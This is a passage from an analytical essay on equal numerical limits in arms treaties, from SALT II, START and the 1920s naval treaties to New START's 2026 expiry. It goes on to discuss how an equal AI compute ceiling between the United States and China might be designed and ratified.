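Both governments kept to most of SALT II's limits for years without the Senate's consent. Carter said the United States would comply if the Soviet Union did, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, made a similar promise in 1982. Reagan later accused the Soviet Union of violations and abandoned the limits in May 1986. According to Atomic Archive, he still said at the time that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly.

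### Counting warheads and payload

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. Unlike SALT, it limited each country's total warheads and throw-weight. Each country could have 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The total throw-weight of each country's ballistic missiles could not exceed 3,600 metric tons.

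START I limited each side's throw-weight to about 7.9 million pounds, close to the 8 million that Kissinger had thought almost impossible to negotiate in 1974. By 1991 the Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was in crisis. The limit required the Soviet Union to give up nearly half its throw-weight, while the United States was already below it. START I also allowed 154 heavy ICBMs, half the Soviet force, which was technically an equal limit although only the Soviet Union had any.

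| | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 2,250 | 1,600 deployed | 700 deployed |
| Warheads | No total | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Main sublimits | 1,320, 1,200 and 820 | 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, 1,100 on mobile ICBMs | None on types of weapon |
| Heavy ICBMs | Soviet Union 308, United States 0 | 154 | No separate limit |
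| Missile throw-weight | No total | 3,600 metric tons | No limit |

The Senate approved START I in October 1992 by 93 to 6, ten months after the Soviet Union had broken up. The treaty required the destruction of launchers but not of the warheads taken off them. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware therefore persuaded the Senate to add a condition requiring the president, in any further agreement to reduce strategic weapons, to seek a way to monitor each country's stockpile of warheads and the plants that could make material for more. The treaty's totals also excluded long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Each government promised in a separate declaration to deploy no more than 880 of them.

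### When twenty weapons count as one

President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitri Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Where START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could check a sample. But it counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons the bomber could carry.

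Suppose a country has 60 bombers that can carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles each, or 1,200 in all. New START counts them as 60 warheads. The country may put another 1,490 on its missiles and report a total of 1,550, although it could deliver 2,690. The same bombers would use up very different shares of the earlier ceilings:

| Counting rule | What the 60 bombers count as | Share of the ceiling |
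|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, Soviet reading | 1,200 delivery vehicles | 50 per cent of 2,400 |
| Vladivostok, American reading | 60 delivery vehicles | 2.5 per cent of 2,400 |
| SALT II | 60 delivery vehicles | 2.7 per cent of 2,250 |
| START I, for American bombers | 600 warheads | 10 per cent of 6,000 |
| New START | 60 warheads | 3.9 per cent of 1,550 |

New START's rule of counting each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, had a practical basis. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would have found none. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack, so both governments were willing to count them at less than their capacity.

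The same rule for both countries can still help one more than the other. If the first country has 60 of these bombers and its rival has 20, the first can carry 1,140 weapons that the treaty does not count and its rival only 380, though their official totals may be identical. The negotiators have in effect agreed to an offset, but put it in the definition of a warhead, where few voters will notice it. START I had included an offset openly. It counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and eight for each of the first 180 Soviet ones.

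### The condition of 2010

By 2010 few senators objected to the totals themselves. Critics focused instead on missile defence, the state of the American nuclear laboratories, and shorter-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty in the series had counted. By most public estimates, Russia had several times as many of these weapons as the United States. Adding roughly 2,000 Russian and 500 American shorter-range weapons to New START's equal limit of 1,550 warheads would give Russia 3,550 and the United States 2,050.

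Amending New START would have required Russia's agreement. The Senate refused to amend it and instead attached a condition to its own resolution. Before the treaty could take effect, Obama had to certify that the United States would seek talks with Russia within a year on the gap in shorter-range weapons. He certified this, but no agreement followed.

The two sides had switched positions on whether to count only intercontinental weapons. In 1972 Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft in Europe, and the Senate voted against it. In 2010 American senators thought a count of intercontinental weapons left out too much.

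Obama also promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Congress had asked for a "vigorous" modernisation programme in 1972, and Carter had offered one in 1979. On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, above the 65 needed for a two-thirds majority.

### What five treaties can show

Between 1979 and 2010, presidents submitted five treaties on strategic offensive weapons to the Senate, each setting the same limits for both countries. The five were SALT II, START I, START II, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. The Senate approved START II by 87 to 4 in 1996, but the treaty never took effect. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0.

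SALT II is the best evidence that equal totals are not enough. It had the equality that 56 senators had voted for in 1972, but it was already in serious trouble in the Senate before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Senate approved New START only after Obama had accepted a condition on uncounted weapons and promised more money. Opponents of both treaties focused on what the totals left out.

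It is harder to show that equal totals were necessary. No president in this period asked the Senate to approve a treaty with a lower American total, so nobody knows how senators would have voted on one. Ford plainly believed that an unequal treaty would be too politically dangerous at home, and all his successors chose equal limits, which suggests that they agreed. This is evidence of what presidents expected, and they may have been too cautious.

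Five treaties is also a very small sample, and three of them met almost no opposition, so the argument rests on two contested cases, one of which never reached a vote. Relations with Moscow also explain much of the pattern. The three easy votes came after the Cold War, while SALT II was still before the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. A senator who distrusted the Soviet Union in 1979 might have opposed any treaty and cited the heavy missiles as a respectable reason.

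### Since February 2026

Both countries said they had met New START's limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which stopped the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the limits.

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's main limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he replied to the offer before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In March, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States wanted a new treaty instead of an informal extension.

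New START's expiry left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons and no inspections, according to RFE/RL. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that they agreed to keep talking, but says both seem ready to deploy more weapons.

A return to the old totals may not satisfy Washington. In 2020, the first Trump administration wanted to limit all nuclear warheads, including the shorter-range ones, and to include China, which had never been counted before. China has since expanded its arsenal, and NTI's *The End of New START* predicts that this will make any new build-up more complicated than the Cold War race. Even equal totals are harder to define with three countries, because if each is allowed the same number, any two together can have twice as many as the third.

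## Whether unequal terms can survive at home

The Senate never voted on a strategic arms treaty with a lower American total, but two other agreements help show how unequal terms fare at home. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that set its limit at three-fifths of the American one, and any newspaper reader could compare the figures. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which left both countries with none of that type.

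### Five, five and three

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Article IV, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

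Japan's naval staff had demanded 70 per cent of the American tonnage, or 367,500 tons. They were planning for a war in which the American fleet crossed the Pacific to attack, and they believed an attacker needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, which was less than that margin. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 67 per cent stronger, which was more than it. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

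Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60 per cent. Katō Kanji, his chief naval aide and no relation, wanted to hold out. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55 per cent of America's capital ships and 18 per cent of its national output when the talks began. Katō Kanji considered war inevitable and concluded that a country facing such a rich enemy had to prepare as thoroughly as it could. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the minister saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet.

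Japan also got an offset. Article XIX barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. Without new bases to dock at, the American fleet would have to fight more than 3,000 miles from Hawaii. Japan could therefore have less total tonnage and still be stronger in its own waters. The minister, himself an admiral, defended this bargain at home and became prime minister four months after signing it.

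### The quarrel of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 postponed the building of replacement battleships until the end of 1936, under an article reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It also limited smaller warships, and Japan got much better terms on those.

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
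| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60 per cent |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70 per cent |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 per cent |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 per cent |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.8 per cent |

The total was 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent, which is less than the weight of one destroyer. The United States also promised to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so that Japan would stay near 70 per cent in that class until the treaty expired.

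The naval staff still objected. They wanted 70 per cent in heavy cruisers specifically, and about 78,000 tons of submarines, which they planned to use to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the ocean. Japan got full equality only in submarines, and the staff counted even that as a defeat, because an equal limit is a greater loss to the side that relies more on the weapon.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms anyway. His party had won a clear majority in an election that February, during the conference, so voters were not obviously against him. But Katō Kanji, by now chief of the naval staff, argued that the emperor commanded the armed forces and that the cabinet had no right to set their size against the staff's advice. The opposition party made the same argument in parliament. Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified, but in November a nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station,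 and he died of his wounds the following year.

Opponents of the treaties then took control of the navy and pushed out many of the officers who had supported them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. At another conference in London, it demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused because they had to keep fleets in more than one ocean, so equal totals would have made Japan much stronger in the Pacific. Japan walked out in January 1936.

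Japan's aims in Asia changed between 1922 and 1934, while its share of capital ships stayed the same, so wounded pride over the ratio cannot alone explain why it left the treaty when it did. Japanese army officers seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 the government announced that it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned the conquest. To dominate China, Japan needed a fleet strong enough to keep the United States from interfering, and the United States would not knowingly have agreed to a ratio that allowed one.

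American shipbuilding may have mattered too. The United States had built well below its limits for years, so Japan's actual naval strength was more than 60 per cent of America's. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty maximum, and the ratio began to limit Japan's relative strength in practice.

Japan's expansion explains the timing of its exit better than the ratio does. The ratio helps explain why the navy, which had less at stake in Manchuria than the army, was so keen to leave. It gave Katō Kanji and his allies a simple grievance they could repeat for more than a decade. Even so, the treaty's explicit inequality lasted almost fifteen years from signature, about three times as long as SALT I was meant to last.

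### Unequal cuts to zero

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The gap in warheads was wider, because 654 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried three each. If the rest, on both sides, carried one each, the Soviet Union gave up 3,154 warheads, nearly four times the American number.

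The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Unlike any other equal limit, zero is equal by every measure. SALT II's critics could accept 2,250 launchers for each side and still complain about throw-weight, but two countries with no missiles of a given kind also have equal throw-weight, warheads and accuracy in that kind, so they need no counting rule or exchange rate. Critics could object only to what the treaty left out, and some conservatives argued that Western Europe would now be more exposed to larger Soviet conventional forces.

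But the Senate's vote is poor evidence that people will accept an unequal sacrifice, since the United States made the smaller one. The harder test was in Moscow, but the Communist Party controlled the legislature there, so ratification was safe. There was resentment in the Soviet armed forces, especially over the SS-23. Soviet officers put the missile's range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold, but Gorbachev gave up all 239 of them.

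The Washington conference is a better test. In his opening proposal Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, offered to scrap about 846,000 tons of capital ships, built and unfinished, and asked Britain to scrap about 583,000, which would leave the two countries equal. The final terms differed in detail, and the Senate approved them by 74 to 1. The legislature of the country that gave up more therefore accepted the loss in return for an equal result. The loss was easy to accept, though, because much of the American tonnage was still under construction and Congress did not want to pay to finish it. Ford's advisers had the opposite problem after Vladivostok, because they had to find money to build up to an equal ceiling.

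### Negotiating at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a game that a leader plays at two tables, one with foreign negotiators and the other with the people at home whose approval the leader needs, whether or not they hold a formal vote. Putnam called the set of all agreements that would get that approval a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

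Suppose the only issue is how many more launchers the Soviet Union may have than the United States. If the Senate would approve any Soviet lead up to 200 and the Politburo would approve any lead from zero upwards, the two governments could agree on any figure from 0 to 200. If the president can convince Moscow that the Senate will accept only zero, he gets equal totals, because zero is the only figure both sides would approve. A government with a demanding legislature can therefore bargain harder, but if the legislature demands too much, no deal is possible.

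Ford's talks at Vladivostok fit this description as far as launchers go. Domestic politics narrowed what he could accept on launchers, so he gave up the limit on heavy missiles, which voters watched less closely, in exchange for equal totals.

Putnam opens with an exchange of unlike concessions that survived at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In each country some officials already wanted the step, and the foreign promises helped them win the argument. Arms agreements seldom have this advantage, because hardly anyone at home gains directly from having fewer missiles. An offset therefore needs supporters who have other reasons to back it.

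### What senators charge for their votes

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, asked why hawkish presidents get arms treaties approved more easily than dovish ones. They built a mathematical model and compared it with four agreements. In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its armed forces and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician judges the result by this formula:

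Value = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the rivals are competing for, multiplied by the weight the politician puts on it, *g*, which is high for hawks.

In an invented example, the United States spends 20 per cent and its rival 10 per cent. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 considers 20 per cent exactly right and would cut only if the rival cut too. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would cut American spending to 10 per cent even if the rival did nothing. Senators can infer from the hawk's signature on a treaty that the rival will probably comply, but they can't infer this from the dove's, because the dove might have signed whether or not the rival was likely to comply.

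The dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who knows the subject and is known to be tough. The senator can ask for concessions in return, typically more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains informative even though everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a hawkish expert would demand far more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

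| Agreement | American limit compared with the rival's | What the president offered | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (Nixon) | Lower in launchers | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber, which he wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (Carter) | Equal totals | About 4 per cent more for defence | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty (George W. Bush) | Equal | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START (Obama) | Equal | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

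In these cases, the president's reputation predicts the Senate's response better than how equal the terms were. The only agreement that set a lower limit for the United States passed almost unanimously, but it was temporary and needed only a majority.

Carter had to offer more defence spending as he bargained for Senate support. Sam Nunn of Georgia, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military matters, wanted it to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent. In December 1979 he moved to about 4, but five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him with their doubts. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close to getting the treaty through, and cite a historian's judgement that it would have passed in August. The letter suggests that he was still some way short of the votes he needed in December.

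Four agreements are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effects of his party or of relations with Moscow at the time. The model also doesn't directly cover matching totals. In it, a lower ceiling matters only if it reduces the country's share of what the rivals are competing for, so a respected hawk could in principle endorse unequal terms and persuade the Senate to accept them. Jackson was the obvious candidate to do this in 1972, but he used his standing to demand equality in the next agreement.

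### Voters

Most voters never compare the two sides' totals. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, weeks before the vote on New START, in which a majority supported the treaty but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. ELISS's *New Report* (2024) surveyed 5,002 people in the United States and Europe in autumn 2023 and also found limited knowledge of nuclear arms control. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 per cent of Americans backed arms control talks with Russia and China, although respondents knew little about specific agreements.

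People who know little about an agreement can still react strongly once a politician tells them it is unfair. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans, found that official criticism increased opposition to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, especially when the criticism concerned security. The complaint about Soviet heavy missiles could have worked this way in 1979.

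Experiments on trade come closest to testing whether people care about their country's gain or its lead over other countries. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, described possible trade policies to 2,350 Americans in December 2013. They kept the number of American jobs gained the same and varied whether the trading partner gained jobs too. Overall, the partner's gain made no clear difference to support. People who saw trade as a contest, or who generally preferred hierarchy to equality, liked the policy better when the other country lost.

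In August 2018, during the trade war with China, an online experiment with 1,733 Americans compared support for freer trade when both countries would gain with support when the partner would gain more. Researchers told one group that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and Chinese. They told another group that both would benefit, but that the Chinese would gain significantly more. Support was 0.71 points lower in the second group, on a scale from 0 to 6. When the partner was an unnamed country, the drop was only 0.29 points and could have been due to chance.

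A fall of 0.71 is noticeable but far from outright rejection, and who the rival is seems to matter. The sample came from a website where people do small paid tasks, so it was not representative, although the result held after the researchers reweighted it. Concern about relative gains might also be stronger for weapons than for imports, since a rival can use an advantage in weapons against you.

The evidence is better on which leaders can win public support for a conciliatory policy. According to PoliSciData, a teaching website, survey experiments by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that hawkish leaders have a clear advantage at home when they seek better relations with a rival, even if the effort fails. Voters trust such leaders more and often come to see them as moderates.

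None of this evidence tests public support for an unequal ceiling. Voice of the People briefed Americans on New START before asking whether to extend it, but told them the limits were equal. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could offer half the sample a treaty allowing each country 2,400 launchers, and the other half a treaty allowing the United States 2,200 and its rival 2,400, with an American lead in something else written into the text. They could then repeat the test with a politician attacking the unequal treaty.

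There is less evidence still from China. Nguyen reports parallel experiments on trade in China and the United States, which support the idea that citizens of a rising power favour cooperation more than citizens of a declining one. If this also holds for arms, unequal terms might be easier to defend to the Chinese public than to the American one. But the Chinese public has no vote on treaties, and the views of the party leadership and the armed forces probably matter most.

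### Officers and officials

Steven Kull, a psychotherapist who turned to studying nuclear policy, interviewed 84 American defence experts for his book *Minds at War*. He chose people known for favouring new weapons, among them former defence secretaries, former members of the Joint Chiefs and members of Congress. According to The New York Review of Books (1989), most of them admitted, at least some of the time, that the United States could deter an attack without matching each Soviet weapon, but they still wanted to match each one.

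Some simply thought that more was better. Others said that allies, poorer countries or nervous American voters believed the balance mattered, and would drift towards Moscow or lose heart if the United States seemed to be behind. A former member of the Joint Chiefs told Kull that he was not really worried about the military balance himself, but wanted to keep up because third-world governments "just count" missiles and submarines when judging strength.

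Kull's interviews are good evidence of why officials insisted on matching numbers, but very weak evidence that foreign governments or voters did, because he interviewed the people who predicted the reaction rather than those who were supposed to have it. General Jones had made the same prediction about NATO allies in 1974. The reviewer added that officials had created some of the fear themselves, because the allies heard them announce dangerous imbalances to get money for weapons.

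*A Hearing for the Hawk* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) is more skeptical of Kull. It argues that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, so a weapon with no military use may still have a purpose if it affects that belief. The objection is fair, but it supports matching only if Soviet leaders judged American resolve by the totals, and Kull's subjects could not show that they did.

Military services have a more concrete reason to care about the numbers, since limits restrict what they can buy. Kreps and colleagues argue that an American treaty needs the Joint Chiefs' support, though that support is not always sufficient. In 1972 the Chiefs and the defense secretary asked for Trident and the B-1 before they would back SALT I. In 1979 a Pentagon official wrote anonymously that the Chiefs were using SALT II "as a tacit lever in strengthening US defense posture". Hamaguchi's government also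 promised its navy more ships and aircraft of types the London treaty did not limit, but Katō Kanji's faction still wanted to leave it.

If officials can make an imbalance seem dangerous, they may also be able to declare it harmless. Reagan entered office warning of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American silos. In 1983 a commission he had appointed, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, in effect declared the window closed, and the alarm faded without any large change in the forces.

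## The case for an equal AI count

SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. For an AI agreement between the United States and China, the best candidate for an equal total is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could check independently. Nobody can yet measure in a comparable way whether an AI system is dangerous, but a chip is at least a physical object with a known speed.

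Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why chips should be practical to count. Chips are expensive and specialised, developing a leading model takes thousands of them, and their production is concentrated in a short supply chain. Inspectors could therefore track them from the factory to the data centre. They could not track an algorithm this way, because an engineer can remember it and take it to another company.

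Jackson's argument that technical leads don't last applies more strongly to AI than to missiles. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is at most a third of the lead in missile technology that Laird claimed in 1972. If a president accepted a lower limit on chips because American algorithms were better, the advantage might disappear within a year while the lower limit remained.

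Legislators would also find algorithms harder to judge than Jackson's colleagues found warheads. Anyone can compare two compute totals, but AI companies keep their best methods secret, so a senator would have to take a company's or an intelligence agency's word for how much a lead in algorithms was worth.

### Equal stock or equal rule

Two countries can match their compute in different ways. With an equal stock, each is allowed the same total amount. With an equal rule, both accept the same limit on every training run (the computation that produces a new AI model), but each can own as many chips as it likes.

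Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose equal limits on AI training. They measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new runs above 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

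This limit is so strict that both countries would have to stop training new models with as much compute as their companies have already used. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about five times the limit to train gpt-oss-120B. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

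The limit can be roughly converted into a number of chips. The usual reference chip, the H100 made by the American company Nvidia, performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second at half its peak speed.

10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 23,000 chip-days

At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in 23 days, while 16 would take about four years. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so nobody could break the main limit quickly with a small hidden cluster. But 16 chips could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, so the approval requirement would be harder to enforce than the main limit.

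An equal rule can leave the two countries very unequal. If one has 8 million H100s and the other 2 million, the first could do about 126,000 training runs of the maximum size each year and the second about 32,000. The authority that approves runs could limit their number, but the proposal also lets both countries keep using existing models, and the country with four times as many chips could run four times as many copies at once. The equal rule therefore leaves in place most of the imbalance in how much work AI can do for each country's economy or army.

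The rule also favours whichever country has the better models when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, but the plan might protect that lead at first, because it bans new training and leaves existing models in use. A Chinese company that had not yet matched the best American model could not lawfully use more than 10^24 operations to train a rival. China might reasonably see this as freezing an American lead, much as Jackson saw SALT I as freezing a Soviet one.

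An equal stock would address the imbalance in chips directly, but someone would have to count each country's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system that could supply the figures. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and new AI chips would contain a secure processor that could prove how their owners had used them. Aarne and Petrie intend the system for several kinds of agreement, including guarantees about the balance of power. A treaty capping the total compute in each country's data centres could use the same register.

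A small amount of cheating also matters less under an equal stock than under an equal rule. Suppose each country may have 5 million H100s and one of them hides another 50,000. It has exceeded an equal stock by 1 per cent, which would hardly change the balance. But those hidden chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about half a day, and in a few weeks they could train a model far above the limit. Enforcing an equal rule therefore requires a much more complete search for hidden chips than enforcing an equal stock does.

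### Where to put the ceiling

In the simplest example of an equal stock, State A has 8 million chips and State B has 2 million, all of the same type.

| Equal ceiling | State A gives up | State B may add | Most the two could have together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0 | 6 million | 16 million |
| 5 million | 3 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| 2 million | 6 million | 0 | 4 million |

Each of the three ceilings would apply equally to both states, but the results would be very different. At 8 million, State A keeps all its chips but can lose its lead, because State B may quadruple its stock. At 2 million, State A has to idle three-quarters of its chips. At 5 million, State A gives up 3 million chips and State B may add 3 million, which would leave the combined total unchanged.

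Two countries under the same ceiling can together have at most twice that ceiling, so an equal ceiling lowers the combined total only if it is below the average of their two stocks, which is 5 million here. Governments that only want parity could choose any of the three figures. If they also want to slow AI development, they need a ceiling below 5 million, and State A has to make most or all of the cuts.

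The nuclear record suggests they would choose a higher ceiling. Kissinger expected one side's force to be larger than the other's, and the Vladivostok ceiling was four-fifths of the way from the smaller to the larger. The same proportion would put the chip ceiling at 6.8 million. State A would give up 1.2 million chips, State B could add 4.8 million, and their combined total could rise from 10 million to 13.6 million.

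The cost to State A would be large at any of the lower ceilings. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 3 million chips are worth about $94 billion. Companies own most AI chips in the United States, so Congress would have to decide whether to compensate them, a question Soviet leaders did not face with their launchers.

State A could reduce the loss by letting old chips wear out. If it retired a fifth of its original stock each year without replacement, it would go from 8 million chips to 5 million in just under two years. It could also sell its surplus of 3 million to State B, which would have room for all of them. But switching the surplus off would not satisfy State B, because State A could switch the chips back on far faster than anyone could rebuild a missile silo.

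State B has a different worry, because permission to have 5 million chips is of little use to a country that can neither make nor buy them. SALT I gave the United States a similar right, to extra submarine missile tubes that it could not build in time. China could be in the same position if Washington signed an equal ceiling and kept its export controls. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a right to buy chips up to the ceiling, and Congress might find that harder to accept than the ceiling.

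### What counts as a chip

Counting chips one by one would soon stop working. A country with a ceiling of 5 million chips could replace 5 million H100s with chips three times as fast and have the equivalent of 15 million H100s without exceeding its limit. An equal total should therefore count capacity in H100-equivalents or operations per second, and the parties would have to agree on a conversion for every new type of chip. SALT II similarly counted every launcher by the type of missile tested for it.

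Even capacity is an imperfect measure. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but much more memory, so it can run large models faster. A treaty that measured only peak speed would treat the two as equal. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical definition of an AI chip will have flaws, and want governments to monitor the thresholds and renegotiate them when necessary. They think a treaty could probably exempt consumer graphics chips.

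The two governments would also have to agree on whose chips they are counting. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

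Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents its chips to a Chinese company. The treaty would put those chips in the American total if it counted by owner, in the Chinese total if it counted by user, and in neither if it counted by location. The dispute would resemble the one over forward-based aircraft, and chips in allied countries could cause the same trouble as British and French submarines did.

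These uncertainties make it hard to say how many chips each country has. Neither government publishes a national total. In early 2025 researchers working with Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and both countries have built a great deal since. The estimate supports the claim that the United States has a large lead, but is much too rough to use for setting a ceiling.

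China may also be relying less on American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sales figures from American companies would therefore miss a growing share of the Chinese total, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

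### A lead or a tie

American politicians already argue about how many chips China should get and how good those chips should be. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Congress left the act out of the final law in December. The same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

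These fights show that politicians can follow an argument about chips, but hardly anyone involved wanted the two countries to be equal. Supporters of tighter controls wanted to slow China down, and supporters of sales wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. Trump measured the American lead in years and meant to preserve it. He told Fox News in November that he might let China buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced line, in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

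Bessent took the same view, telling CNBC that American AI companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. An administration that believes this will see an equal ceiling for both countries as a loss.

The politics are therefore nearly the reverse of those in 1972. Jackson wanted equality because the United States was behind. A ceiling of 5 million chips for each country would meet the test in his amendment, but his successors would be defending a treaty under which the United States cut its stock while China added to its own. The 2018 trade experiment, in which a larger Chinese gain lowered Americans' support, suggests that these terms could reduce American support for the treaty.

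The naval cuts of 1922 are a precedent for a leading country accepting parity, but they spared Congress the cost of finishing the ships. Cuts to AI chips would bring taxpayers no such saving to make up for them, because American companies are buying the chips with their own money and want more.

Some Americans want to go much further than a ceiling. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The statement's signers may accept a treaty with China, but their signatures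 do not show whether they would insist on equal numbers in it.

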